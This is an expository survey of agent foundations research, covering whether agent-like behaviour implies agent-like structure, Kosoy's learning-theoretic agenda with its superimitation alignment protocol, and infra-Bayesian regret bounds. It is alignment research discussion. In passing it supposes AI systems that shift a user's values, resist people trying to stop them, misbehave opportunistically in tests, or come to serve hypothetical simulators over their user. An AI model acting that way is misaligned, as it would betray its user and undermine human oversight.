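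But a program that calculates isn't necessarily an agent. A table of all sums of two ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰ rows, while a program that uses the addition method taught in school needs only a few lines. That program passes both parts of the filter if the environments contain only addition problems.

Mazes have the same weakness. In a maze without loops, a policy that follows the left-hand wall always gets out, so success in every such maze is not evidence of planning. Altair would require a more diverse environment class, but how diverse it should be is an open question. If the class is too broad, nothing can learn to do well in it. Wentworth says a proof of failure in such a class would not count as a disproof, because the real world has a lot of helpful regularity.

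Some environments require memory without requiring a planner. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* describes one with two buttons, where one raises a number and the other lowers it. The buttons' roles vary from run to run, so a policy that brings the number to a target has to learn which button is which and remember it. After that, it only has to press the raising button when the number is too low and the lowering button when it is too high.

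### Pathogens, evolution and robots

Flint suggested several counterexamples in the comments on Wentworth's post. One was that a pathogen released into a large population might make everyone cough, although it has no world model and makes no plans. Adam Jermyn replied that a pathogen that doesn't evolve can't do this robustly, because people become immune or develop vaccines. An agent could respond by finding another way to make people cough.

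A pathogen that does evolve is a harder case. Jermyn said that natural selection has a sort of world model, since it adapts an organism's DNA to its surroundings, and that it does a very short-sighted kind of planning. But this description needs so many caveats that Jermyn suspected "world model" and "planning" might be the wrong concepts. Flint agreed. Definitions loose enough to include evolution may also include almost anything that reliably produces a result, but if the definitions exclude it, then evolution has steered much of the planet's surface without agent structure.

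Flint also described a computer that builds simple robots to collect some resource. Each day it makes more robots like those that did best the day before, and it is hard to say where its world model is. To speed this up, its engineers could train a predictor on video of the robots and then search for the designs with the best predicted results. The system would then have an obvious world model and planner. Flint took this to show that human engineers happen to like designs with these separate parts, and that natural systems need not have them. But the example also gives some support to Wentworth, because the engineers added the separate parts to make the process faster.

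### Merging the model with the planner

Flint's most serious objection is that one can take an agent with separate parts and blend them together. Suppose a greenhouse controller doesn't know whether its heater is faulty. In the usual design, it works out the probability of a fault from past temperatures and then improves its heating plan in light of that probability. Flint's alternative starts with an arbitrary plan and repeats three steps:

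1. Guess several possible worlds at random.
2. Score each guess by how well it fits the past temperatures.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to suit each guessed world, with larger adjustments for guesses that fit better.

On average, these adjustments point in the same direction as those in the usual design, so both controllers should end up with the same plan. But the second controller never stores the probability of a fault or any other summary of its beliefs. Someone reading its machine code might find it very hard to tell the model from the planner.

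The scoring rule is arguably still a separate piece of the program that serves as a model, though Flint suspected that further mixing could hide that too. A better objection is that the blended design wastes computation. If only one guess in a million fits the evidence, nearly all of the controller's work is useless. Flint accepted that the design needs more computation, and said it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must keep modeling and planning separate.

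This reply doesn't yet work for Altair's filter, which limits a program's length but not its running time. Flint's program is about as short as the usual one, so it would pass the filter. A theorem that requires separate parts therefore seems to need a limit on computation as well.

Brains are a reason to doubt that efficiency always leads to separation. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the parts of the brain that predict are not functionally separate from those that control muscles, store memories and process sensory feedback. It adds that much of the brain's organization reflects accidents of evolution, so the brain may not show what an efficient design looks like.

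### Why a recoverable model need not be a part

Richens and colleagues recover a world model from an agent's choices, without examining its internals. Their procedure would give the same result for a planner and a giant look-up table that made the same choices. The observer's algorithm builds the model, and the agent may contain nothing that corresponds to it. In the hidden-state case that Cifuentes studied, a list of correct first moves would be enough to recover a model, since the agent can act at random after that.

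Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make the observer part of the definition of having beliefs. They prove that if an agent and its environment together stay within some set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees, an observer can always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensor input. Roughly, the observer can interpret each internal state of the agent as the belief that the environment is in one of the conditions that can occur alongside that state while the agent and environment stay within the good set.

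The model in Virgo and colleagues' theorem may be trivial. If a heater with no controls happens to keep a room in the right range, its one internal state stands for an unchanging belief that conditions are as they need to be. They use this to explain why simple robots can do well with no apparent model. They also say that different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same system, although the patterns that make such interpretations possible are real. The theorem applies to almost any successful regulator, so it can't distinguish the ones with agent structure.

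A recovered model can also be wrong. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers agents that are good at some goals and bad at others. When an agent is not competent at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which its behavior would count as competent. An observer who assumes competence may then recover a model that "merely rationalizes the observed behavior". The remedy is to check which parts of the environment the agent has mastered and to trust the recovered model only there.

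Nayebi's theorem about memory comes closer to a result about structure, but it only requires the memory to differ somehow between situations that call for different bets. The difference could be spread across an entire network and mixed up with everything else the network does.

Most of Dovetail's work since 2024 has also been on world models. Dovetail's *Our Writings* includes explanations of the good regulator theorem, the internal model principle and the proof by Richens and Everitt. It also includes a generalization of the good regulator theorem and Harwood's result on tables. These address one of the weaker results that Altair listed as possibilities, that successful policies end up containing a model of their environment. There has been much less progress on planners and values, and the degree of agent structure is still undefined.

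### Language models as a test case

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) argues that language models already behave capably without any apparent agent structure. On this view, a model holds a huge number of small procedures, which can use each other's output, and chooses among them with a fairly shallow calculation. As evidence, the post cites models' tendency to try one strategy after another, seldom using the details of a failure to make a better plan. It also cites their misbehavior in tests, which looks opportunistic rather than part of a larger scheme.

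If this is right, Altair's filter has another gap. A collection of reusable procedures is far shorter than a table with a row for every history, so a limit on length may favor clever compression whether or not it involves planning.

Commenters were skeptical of the post's conclusions. One pointed out that people also rely mostly on shallow heuristics. Others disputed the claim that a model can pass only about ten bits (one word or word fragment) from each step to the next, because later steps can also use internal results from earlier ones, which carry far more information. Many shallow steps in a row may also add up to planning, a possibility the post explicitly leaves open for models that reason at length before answering. The evidence concerns how models behaved in early 2026, so it has the same limitation as any other inference from behavior to structure.

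### What an answer would mean

If agent-like behavior mostly does imply agent-like structure, Dovetail expects that developers could put a lower bound on how agentic a system is by looking only at its performance. They already measure performance during training, so this would take little extra work. Dovetail's *Defining agents* adds that a formal criterion might help researchers find where a system represents its world model and values, and perhaps change what it searches for.

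Under the bound, high performance would show that a system has at least some agent structure, but low performance would not show that it has none. A commenter on *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* worried that the most dangerous structure may be the kind that doesn't affect behavior until later. The commenter compared this to a button that turns on a current in a wire. The box between them might hold a simple switch, or a radio link to a remote computer that decides whether to close the circuit. The post's author replied that more information, such as the delay after each press, could help distinguish the two.

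If the answer is no, some systems can perform well across a wide range of environments without being agents. Dovetail concludes that these systems would be less dangerous, and that knowing how to build them would reduce the pressure to build agents. This conclusion needs more support, because good performance in Wentworth's version means steering distant parts of the world, and a system that does this can cause harm whatever its structure, as a pathogen does. A non-agent might lack the ability to keep pursuing the same result by new means when people try to stop it, but that depends on how many situations of this kind the environment class already includes.

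Altair also hopes that a proof would settle what an agent is. In 1948 Shannon set out a few conditions that any measure of uncertainty should meet. For example, the measure should increase with the number of equally likely outcomes, and splitting one choice into two successive choices should not change the total. Only one formula meets them all, apart from the choice of unit, and Altair says people found this a highly convincing reason to adopt it. If a simple condition on performance implied one specific structure, we would have a similar reason to call that structure an agent.

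Shannon's result was convincing largely because it excluded every other formula. A bound on one definition of agent structure would not exclude other definitions, since someone else might prove an equally good bound for a different one. Altair's list of possible theorems includes one that is strong enough, which states that the only optimal policy is the one with an agent structure. The look-up table refutes this theorem unless it limits the length of policies, and Flint's blended program is a likely counterexample unless the theorem also limits their running time.

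## The learning-theoretic agenda as a complete program

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is meant to cover every step from learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time a learner needs, to an AI system that researchers can prove is aligned. By contrast, even a solution to the agent structure problem would not show how to build a safe AI system. Kosoy first described the agenda in 2018 and gave a fuller account in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

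### Why alignment would need a theory

Kosoy argues that a theory of alignment has to cover agents because both the threat and her proposed remedy are agents. The risks she has in mind come from systems that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to plan for goals that people don't share. Her solution relies on a system of the same kind, which would plan for the right goals and protect humanity from the dangerous ones.

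Her next premise, which Soares and Fallenstein share, is that experiments alone can't justify trusting such a system. Without a theory, it is hard to know whether the results will hold for other tasks or for systems of other sizes and designs. Kosoy expects theory and data together to support predictions that neither could support alone.

She also thinks a theory would let researchers use a mathematical model of an AI system and its surroundings to prove that a design is aligned, or at least to find strong support for a conjecture that it is. They would then only have to check the model's assumptions, instead of trusting a chain of informal steps that could each contain a mistake. The theory's concepts would help even people who never calculate anything, just as the concepts of heat, work and entropy make it easier to think about engines.

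The agenda's boldest premise is that every fundamental question about agency matters for alignment. Kosoy supports it with a dilemma about any aspect of agency that nobody understands. An AI system that lacks this aspect is probably too weak to protect humanity. If a system has it, the designers don't know how or why, and the system is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target that they are likely to miss if a large effect is unexplained.

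Both halves of the dilemma are open to doubt. The first applies only if the system's job is to defend humanity, rather than something narrower, such as checking proofs. The second depends on ignorance usually leading to failure, but steam engines worked for more than a century before Carnot explained what limits their efficiency. Engineers could learn from each boiler explosion, however, so Kosoy's premise is more plausible where the first failure might leave no chance to try again. The dilemma also doesn't help researchers choose what to study first, since it makes every question relevant.

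### The comparison with cryptography

Kosoy compares the role of proof in alignment to its role in cryptography. Cryptographers can rarely prove outright that nobody can break a code. Instead, they define what an attacker can do and what counts as breaking the code. They then prove that anyone who broke it could also solve a problem mathematicians believe is hard, such as factoring large numbers. That belief is only a conjecture, but it is simple and explicit, and many people have tried to refute it.

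As Kosoy points out, a provably secure protocol is no help if someone uses their birthday as a password. Developers would likewise have to check that an alignment proof's assumptions hold for the real system, which might require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. But cryptographers have precise definitions of security, whereas the agenda still has to find a satisfactory definition of alignment. Cryptographers can also invite attacks on a code for years before anyone relies on it. Assumptions about human values, or about a system smarter than its testers, would be much harder to test this way.

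### What is wrong with AIXI

Kosoy derives the agenda's problems from the defects of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. She lists five:

- Computation. No computer can run AIXI, and versions that limit the running time of its programs are typically still far too slow.
- Guarantees for each environment. AIXI does as well as possible on average over all computable environments, but we live in only one, and AIXI might do badly in it.
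- Values about things not observed. AIXI cares only about what it observes. People can care about how many others have malaria, whether or not they ever see the figures.
- The agent's privileged viewpoint. AIXI looks for short programs that predict its own observations. Physicists look for simple equations about particles and fields, and it would be horrifically complicated to write the laws of physics in terms of the colors on someone's retina.
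- Non-ideal agents. AIXI is a standard of perfection. A theory should also identify which real systems are agents and what they want, including agents that evolution or training produces by accident.

Fast algorithms exist for Markov decision processes with few states, but they assume that no mistake is permanent, usually don't favor simple explanations, and can't represent a complicated world. For example, a world of 20 objects that can each be in 10 states has 10²⁰ possible states.

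Averaging over the possibilities that the observations leave open, the obvious way to handle unobserved values, has two problems. First, a guarantee about the average doesn't establish how well the agent does in the actual world. Suppose a health ministry's reports show no malaria. With probability 0.9 the reports are right, and with probability 0.1 the reporting system has failed and 1,000 people are ill. The average is 100 cases, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. Second, agents with different sensors would have no common terms in which to say that they want the same thing.

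Kosoy wants guarantees for each environment partly because they describe what an agent can learn and how fast. This follows from her view that an agent has learned a fact when it acts optimally given that fact. For instance, an AI system that has to learn human values must be able to do so in a practical amount of time. Kosoy also notes that evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can design rockets. She takes this as a hint that some general guarantee applies to them.

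### A trap and a password

The usual guarantee in reinforcement learning is a regret bound. A useful bound grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes two simple cases that rule out such bounds.

The first involves a trap, a mistake that the agent can never undo. Suppose a greenhouse controller has two unlabeled switches, and its first press is final. One switch starts the heater, which gives a reward of 1 per hour from then on. The other burns out the wiring, which gives a reward of −1 per hour forever. Over 1,000 hours, the totals are 1,000 and −1,000, so the wrong choice has a regret of 2,000. A controller that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1,000 however the switches are wired, and any other way of choosing does worse under one of the two wirings. The worst-case expected regret therefore averages at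 least 1 per hour, no matter how long the controller runs. Since AIXI's hypotheses include environments like these, no useful regret bound can cover them all.

A commenter on the post pointed out that animals and scientists do deal with traps. Evolution produced a fear of cliff edges after enough individuals had fallen, and scientists can test a theory that predicts a disaster by checking its harmless predictions first. But this works only if safe observations carry information about dangerous actions, and the example of the two switches has no such clues. One of Kosoy's proposals is to give the agent some actions known to be safe and let it use them to discover others. The guarantee would then compare the agent with the best policy that uses only safe actions the agent could discover this way.

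The second case has no traps. A terminal accepts a 20-bit password one bit at a time and resets after a wrong password. After the right password, the agent can earn a reward of 1 per step indefinitely. There are 1,048,576 possible passwords, so trying them in turn takes about 524,000 attempts on average, or 10.5 million steps. Yet the environment is simple. Its description needs only the fixed rules and the 20 bits of the password, and an agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other in under 40 steps.

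Kosoy considers a bound of this form, up to logarithmic factors:

regret ≤ K^α · τ^β · T^δ, with δ < 1

Here K is the length of the environment's description, τ is the longest time needed to get from one state to another, T is the total time, and the exponents are constants. Each extra bit in the password adds one bit to K and about two steps to τ, but doubles the length of the search. During the search the agent gets almost none of the reward an informed agent would get, so its regret grows in proportion to T. For long enough passwords, the regret exceeds the bound whatever the exponents are.

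No learner could do better, because the password is random and can only be guessed. Kosoy therefore suggests dividing the environment's description into a structured part and a random part, and letting the bound grow exponentially only with the random part. Sophistication, a measure of structured information from algorithmic information theory, might serve for this. She hopes for such a bound but does not prove it.

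The true environment may also not be among the hypotheses a learner can consider, since the world is more complicated than the learner. The problem is worst when the world contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, neither simulation ever finishes. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that a strategy that does well against every strategy in some class may not belong to that class. If Alice's strategy is outside the class, Bob is wrong to assume that she uses one from it. The agenda addresses this problem with infra-Bayesianism, which represents uncertainty with sets of probability distributions.

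### Why expected utility is not on the list

AIXI maximizes expected utility, and Kosoy doesn't consider this a defect. She treats the coherence theorems as evidence for expected utility, because a few natural assumptions lead to one fairly specific mathematical object. She thinks that people who attack individual assumptions miss the point, since nobody should expect a conclusive proof that expected utility is correct. She gives more weight to the success of theories that use it, such as control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. In her view, a productive critic would offer a better alternative or show that some concrete problem can't be solved without one.

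This doesn't fully answer Thornley's criticism. A theorem that assumes preferences are complete can't be evidence that they are. The success of reinforcement learning is also limited evidence, because it mostly concerns machines whose designers chose the objective.

Kosoy attributes people's irrational choices to limited computing power, limited information and noise, because people usually change their behavior when they learn about such a mistake. This explains many errors, but a parent who would rather toss a coin than choose between two children may fully understand the independence axiom and still prefer the coin.

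She does accept some useful departures from expected utility, including quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best; Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of several expected utilities; and infra-Bayesianism itself. She replies that one can rewrite all of these in the standard form. An infra-Bayesian agent, for example, is like a player in a game against an adversary called Murphy. This shows that the mathematics of expected utility remains useful, but it doesn't justify the axioms, because an infra-Bayesian agent can prefer a coin toss between two options to either option, just as the parent does.

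### Measuring how agentic a policy is

To infer what a real system wants, one has to rule out contrived goals, such as the twitching robot's goal of twitching exactly as it does. Kosoy's tentative solution compares the length of two descriptions. For a policy π, a utility function U and a prior M, let π′ be the simplest policy that does at least as well as π at maximizing U under M. The policy's agency is

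g(π) = the maximum over U and M of [K(π′) − K(U, M)]

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the object in brackets. Suppose the shortest policy that matches a chess program's results is 10,000 bits long, and the goal of winning takes 500 bits to describe together with the prior. The chess program then scores at least 9,500. The twitching robot's contrived goal takes about as many bits to describe as its behavior, so that goal gives it a score of about zero. AIXI's score is infinite, because no program can match its performance.

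Kosoy expects that the goal with the highest score, or one close to it, will often be a good guess at what an agent wants. A commenter objected that very capable agents might get low scores, because a program that searches through all possible plans can be quite short. Kosoy agreed, called the measure a toy model, and said it should also count running time. Altair's filter for agent structure doesn't count running time either.

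Kosoy also conjectured that an ideal agent's behavior determines its utility function, apart from changes that make little difference. In the comments, she accepted that the conjecture is "obviously false" as stated. If the agent never takes a certain action, one can change the utility of everything that follows that action without changing what the agent should do. A revised version might be true, but another commenter found a counterexample to one variant. This matters if an AI system is to act on a person's inferred values, because a more capable system would take actions that the person never would, and the person's behavior reveals least about their values in those situations.

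### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's proposed alignment protocol is for an AI system that learns a person's goals and then pursues them much better than the person could. She calls this superimitation. The full protocol was at first PreDCA, then Physicalist Superimitation, and is now Computational Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI system would take three steps:

1. Find all the agents. The hypothesis specifies which computations the universe runs, and the agency measure picks out the ones that are agents.
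2. Identify the user. The system starts up in a room with one person, who reads its output on a screen while it watches through a camera. No other agent affects the system, and is affected by it, so quickly and directly. If no agent or more than one fits this description, the system discards the hypothesis.
3. Infer the user's utility function from the user's policy before the system began to influence them. This removes the incentive to change the user's values, which was the problem with the content recommender.

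The system then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, judging outcomes under each hypothesis by the values of the user it contains. In a refined version, it also infers the beliefs of each possible user and finds a Nash bargain between these users. This defines what the system should maximize, but nobody has a practical algorithm for maximizing it.

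The first step relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, since renamed Formal Computational Realism. This theory describes the universe by the computations it runs, so no agent has a privileged viewpoint. The original version did not let an agent assign negative value to a computation, so the AI system would have ignored, for example, a user's wish that nobody simulate someone in pain. Kosoy later added a note that she has a "seemingly satisfactory solution". The second step works only if the room contains no other agents.

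The third step needs a corrected version of the conjecture about utility functions. Kosoy herself points out that the system can probably infer someone's values perfectly only if the person is already acting optimally, in which case there is nothing to improve. If the person is not acting optimally, errors in the inferred values might cancel out the gains from better planning. Her most promising remedy is to give the AI system more computing power than the user, so that it can plan better for the same goals.

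The system's beliefs can also go wrong. Kosoy would call an AI system aligned if it maximized the user's utility according to the user's own beliefs, perhaps with more evidence. Paul Christiano described one way the system's beliefs could diverge from the user's. Suppose someone elsewhere in the universe might simulate an influential AI system in order to manipulate it. A system like AIXI, whose hypotheses are all about its own observations, could conclude that it is probably in such a simulation and start trying to please the simulators. Its user, whom the simulators have less reason to target, would not believe this.

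Under physicalism, the user should consider the simulation about as likely as the AI system does, because an accurate simulation of the system's surroundings has to include the user. Kosoy generalizes this in the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which states that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar ones and share most of their evidence. The conjecture is still informal, and Kosoy cautions that it may not apply here, since a crude imitation of the user might be enough to fool the system and people may not be physicalist agents.

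### Compositional learning and metacognitive agents

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy calls this protocol one candidate and says that the main areas of work are compositional learning theory, metacognitive agents and situations with several agents.

Compositional learning theory addresses environments with too many states to learn separately. For example, 20 objects with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ combined states. Real environments have structure that a learner can exploit, such as separate parts, or slow processes made up of fast ones. Kosoy wants a language for describing this structure that is rich enough for the real world but still allows fast planning. One candidate builds environments with only two operations, which are combining parts that don't interact and stacking processes on different time scales. A computer can find the best policy for such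 an environment in time polynomial in the length of its description, but the language is still too limited to describe a realistic world.

As part of this work, Kosoy (2025) introduced a setting in *Ambiguous Online Learning* where a forecaster can predict more than one outcome, such as "frost or fog". The forecast is correct if one of these occurs and the true rule allows both. Her preliminary result is a proof that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes in N rounds is always constant, proportional to √N, or N. With 10,000 rounds, that could mean a handful of mistakes, about a hundred, or a mistake in almost every round.

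Kosoy thinks compositional learning theory might explain why deep learning works, or lead to algorithms that compete with it. This could also be a risk, since she has warned that breakthroughs in understanding deep learning might make AI systems more capable.

A metacognitive agent can run programs and learn from their output, as it learns from its sensors. For example, a greenhouse controller could simulate the coming night and treat the result as evidence. Mistakes in these experiments are rarely permanent, so the agent can learn about computations even if the outside world has many traps. Traps make the best plan extremely hard to compute. The agent could use what it has learned to approximate that plan, but it still couldn't tell which of the two switches burns out the wiring.

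Such an agent might also use what it learns to improve its own learning algorithm, so Kosoy hopes for a mathematical account of self-improvement. She acknowledges that some programs are dangerous to run, such as one that exploits a flaw in the hardware or simulates a hostile agent. In a later review of the agenda, she called the metacognitive framework increasingly important but wrote that it still needed an in-depth analysis.

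### What the program borrows and assumes

Of the five candidates, only the learning-theoretic agenda has foundations, a method and an end goal. The method is to start with the simplest precise model, prove what an agent can learn in it and how fast, and add complications only when the model is well understood and clearly inadequate. Kosoy plans to solve most of the foundational problems first, then make the alignment protocol rigorous under unrealistic assumptions, and then gradually replace those assumptions with realistic ones.

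The parts do not yet form a single theory. Kosoy writes that if the separate directions succeed, researchers will still have to merge them. Much of the mathematics comes from outside the agenda. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes textbooks on computational complexity, automata and reinforcement learning, Hutter's work on AIXI, and MIRI's papers on decision theory and logical uncertainty. This is normal for a mathematical program and probably an advantage, since specialists in those fields can check the results.

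The assumption that people are agents with definite values is more questionable. Kosoy argues that anyone who asks whether an AI system is good already assumes that people have values. She compares the concept of human values to the sun's center of mass, which astronomers use successfully even though it has no exact definition, since it isn't clear which particles belong to the sun. Her argument shows that a theory of alignment needs some concept of human values. The protocol depends on the much stronger assumption that a machine can recover a person's utility function from their policy.

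In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time. Her husband, Marcus Ogren, thinks the agenda is far more likely to contribute individual ideas that help other alignment researchers than to be completed. A reviewer of the post suggested that if AI systems take over alignment research, one of their main tasks could be to solve the problems Kosoy poses. The regret bounds would be a natural place to start, since they are already close to precise mathematical questions, whereas the agreement conjecture would first need an exact statement.

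## Infra-Bayesianism, the agenda's theory of uncertainty

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees for such learners assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is on the list. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) reject this assumption for agents in the physical world because that world is too complex for any agent in it to describe exactly.

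A learner whose hypotheses don't include the truth can become certain of something false. Suppose frost comes on 30 percent of nights at random, and a greenhouse controller considers only two possibilities, a 10 percent chance of frost and a 50 percent chance. After 100 nights with 30 frosts, the evidence favors 50 percent by about 1,260 to 1. If heating pays only when the chance of frost is above 3 in 7 (about 43 percent), the controller will heat every night and keep losing money.

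Adding a third hypothesis would solve this case, but not the general problem. Infra-Bayesianism, which Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy introduced in a series of forum posts in 2020, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. A hypothesis can then be true even when a complete description is unattainable. For example, it might specify how a household robot's arm moves and leave open what the people around it will do.

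### Credal sets and the worst case

An incomplete hypothesis is compatible with many probability distributions. Infra-Bayesianism represents it with a credal set, which is a nonempty, closed and convex set of distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its own boundary. For each action, the agent finds the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, and it takes the action for which this value is highest. Requiring the set to be closed and convex doesn't affect this choice, because adding mixtures and boundary points never changes an action's lowest expected utility.

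Both ideas are older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Pathak credit the term "credal set" to the philosopher Isaac Levi, and cite a 1989 paper in which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derive the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences. Uncertainty that no single probability can describe is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the share of red balls is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. One ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and another pays $100 if it is black. The Bayesian in this table considers every share between 0.3 and 0.6 equally likely.

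| Option | Value in the worst case | Value to the Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | $30 | $45 |
| Black ticket | $40 | $55 |
| A coin toss between the two tickets | $50 | $50 |
| Both tickets | $100 | $100 |

The Bayesian chooses the black ticket over the coin toss, but the worst-case agent chooses the coin toss because it then wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. The worst-case agent's preference violates the independence axiom.

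A Bayesian's values for the two tickets add up to $100, whatever the prior. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that people often don't behave this way. In experiments based on Daniel Ellsberg's paradox, they usually pay less for a bet on an urn of unknown composition than for the same bet on an urn with 50 balls of each color, whichever color they bet on. No prior produces this pattern, but a credal set from 0.4 to 0.6 does, since both bets are then worth $40. The experiments don't show whether this is a good way to choose.

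### Keeping plans consistent

Updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, the obvious way to learn from an observation, can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent gets $90 if it is green. Otherwise, the agent learns that it isn't green and can bet on red or blue, winning $90 if the bet is right.

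Before the draw, a plan to bet on blue is worth exactly $60, because 60 of the 90 balls are blue or green. A plan to bet on red is worth only $30 in the worst case, when there are no green balls. So the agent plans to bet on blue. Then it learns that the ball is not green. If it updates every distribution separately, the chance of blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red anywhere from 1/3 to 1. The worst cases are now $0 for blue and $30 for red, so the agent switches to red.

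The mistake is to ignore the money the agent would have won if the ball had been green. If the urn has few blue balls, it has many green ones, so the case that looks worst after the draw was a good case before it. A plain set of distributions cannot represent this.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes and implements the theory's solution. Each member of the set is a distribution multiplied by a scale factor, plus a fixed amount of utility called the offset. After an observation, each member keeps its original probabilities for the outcomes that are still possible and adds the expected utility of the outcomes that are now impossible to its offset.

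If g of the 90 balls are green, the offset in the example is g dollars. Betting on blue is worth (60 − g) + g = 60 dollars for every g, while betting on red is worth 30 + g dollars, which is 30 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan and bets on blue. A final rescaling puts the set into a standard form without changing any choices. If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every option and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

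The drawback of this consistency is that the update depends on the agent's goals as well as on the evidence, because the offset is an amount of utility. Two agents that start with the same credal set and see the same evidence can end up with different belief states if their goals differ.

### Newcomb's problem

Some environments respond to an agent's policy and not only to its actions. In Newcomb's problem, before the agent chooses, a predictor puts money in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A transparent box holds a smaller sum, and the agent may take one box or both. Aryal and colleagues set the amounts at $10 for the opaque box and $1 for the transparent one.

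The original form of infra-Bayesianism handles this with a trick. The hypothesis includes one environment for each possible prediction, and in each, an agent that acts contrary to the prediction gets an infinite reward. The worst case therefore never involves a false prediction. The agent's worst case is $10 if it takes only the opaque box and $1 if it takes both, so it takes only the opaque box.

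Aryal and colleagues instead calculate directly how each policy affects an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. Taking both is better if the predictor's accuracy is below 55 percent. Their simulated agent chose the best policy at each accuracy they tried, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The worst-case rule also contributed little. The agent succeeded because it compared whole policies, and an expected utility maximizer that did the same would have made the same choices.

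### What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

Most of the theorems are about bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms and its choices have no lasting effect on the environment. In the infra-Bayesian version, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. In each round, the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks a distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Regret is the difference between the learner's reward and the best reward that a learner who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee.

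This standard is deliberately weaker than the usual ones. When the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses, mainstream learning theory typically relies on agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best strategy in some class. Kosoy and Pathak note that such guarantees are often computationally infeasible even for simple prediction problems, and that in reinforcement learning they usually require far too much data. Comparing the learner with a guaranteed value avoids some of these impossibility results.

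Kosoy's example in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighborhood make a fixed number of trips on average, but they divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. Stochastic bandit theory doesn't apply, because no setting of the lights has a fixed distribution of results. Adversarial bandit theory allows unpredictable changes, but with infinitely many settings it requires the reward to vary regularly from one setting to the next. That requirement might fail here, because drivers might change their habits abruptly once a red light gets too long. Kosoy's theorem requires regularity only in the constraint, which here is the average number of trips.

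The theorem covers hypotheses that consist of linear equations for the expected outcome. Kosoy proved that after N rounds, regret is at most on the order of

R · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N / S

up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with N. D_Z is the number of dimensions of the hypothesis space, and D_W is the number of independent equations in each hypothesis. R depends on the size of the hypotheses in a suitable norm. S is small if the solutions to a hypothesis's equations only graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes. The number of arms does not appear. Ordinary linear bandits are the special case in which the equations fix the expected reward completely, and even there no learner can do better than √N.

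The algorithm combines optimism with pessimism. Among the hypotheses that still fit the data, it chooses the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm. Either it gets about that reward, or it can use the outcomes to narrow down the hypotheses.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much larger class of problems, including reinforcement learning in separate episodes. They built on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary learning problems. Roughly, it measures how much reward a learner may have to give up because it can't yet distinguish the true model from its current beliefs. In the infra-Bayesian version, if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of the allowed estimation error, and the learner can estimate well enough, then its regret grows more slowly than time, as time raised to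 a power below one. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power, no learner can achieve this.

These bounds are not tight. If the coefficient shrinks as the square root of the error, the upper bound on regret is about T^(3/4) after T rounds and the lower bound is about T^(1/2).

The learner gets its estimates from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The odds can be badly wrong only a limited number of times, because otherwise the true hypothesis's bettor would end up with more money than the market contains.

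In a robust Markov decision process, an adversary picks each transition from a set of allowed distributions. Appel and Kosoy reduced the known regret bound for these processes from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2), where T is the number of episodes. Over a million episodes, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, before multiplying by factors for the number of states, actions and steps. However, their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

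Kosoy and Pathak took up that problem in 2026 and found a polynomial-time algorithm for linear bandits. They proved a regret bound of T^(2/3) mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve it to about √T. The result requires the arms and the outcomes each to fill a ball. If the outcomes instead fill a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes, the problem becomes NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm exists. This holds even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis and only has to find the best arm.

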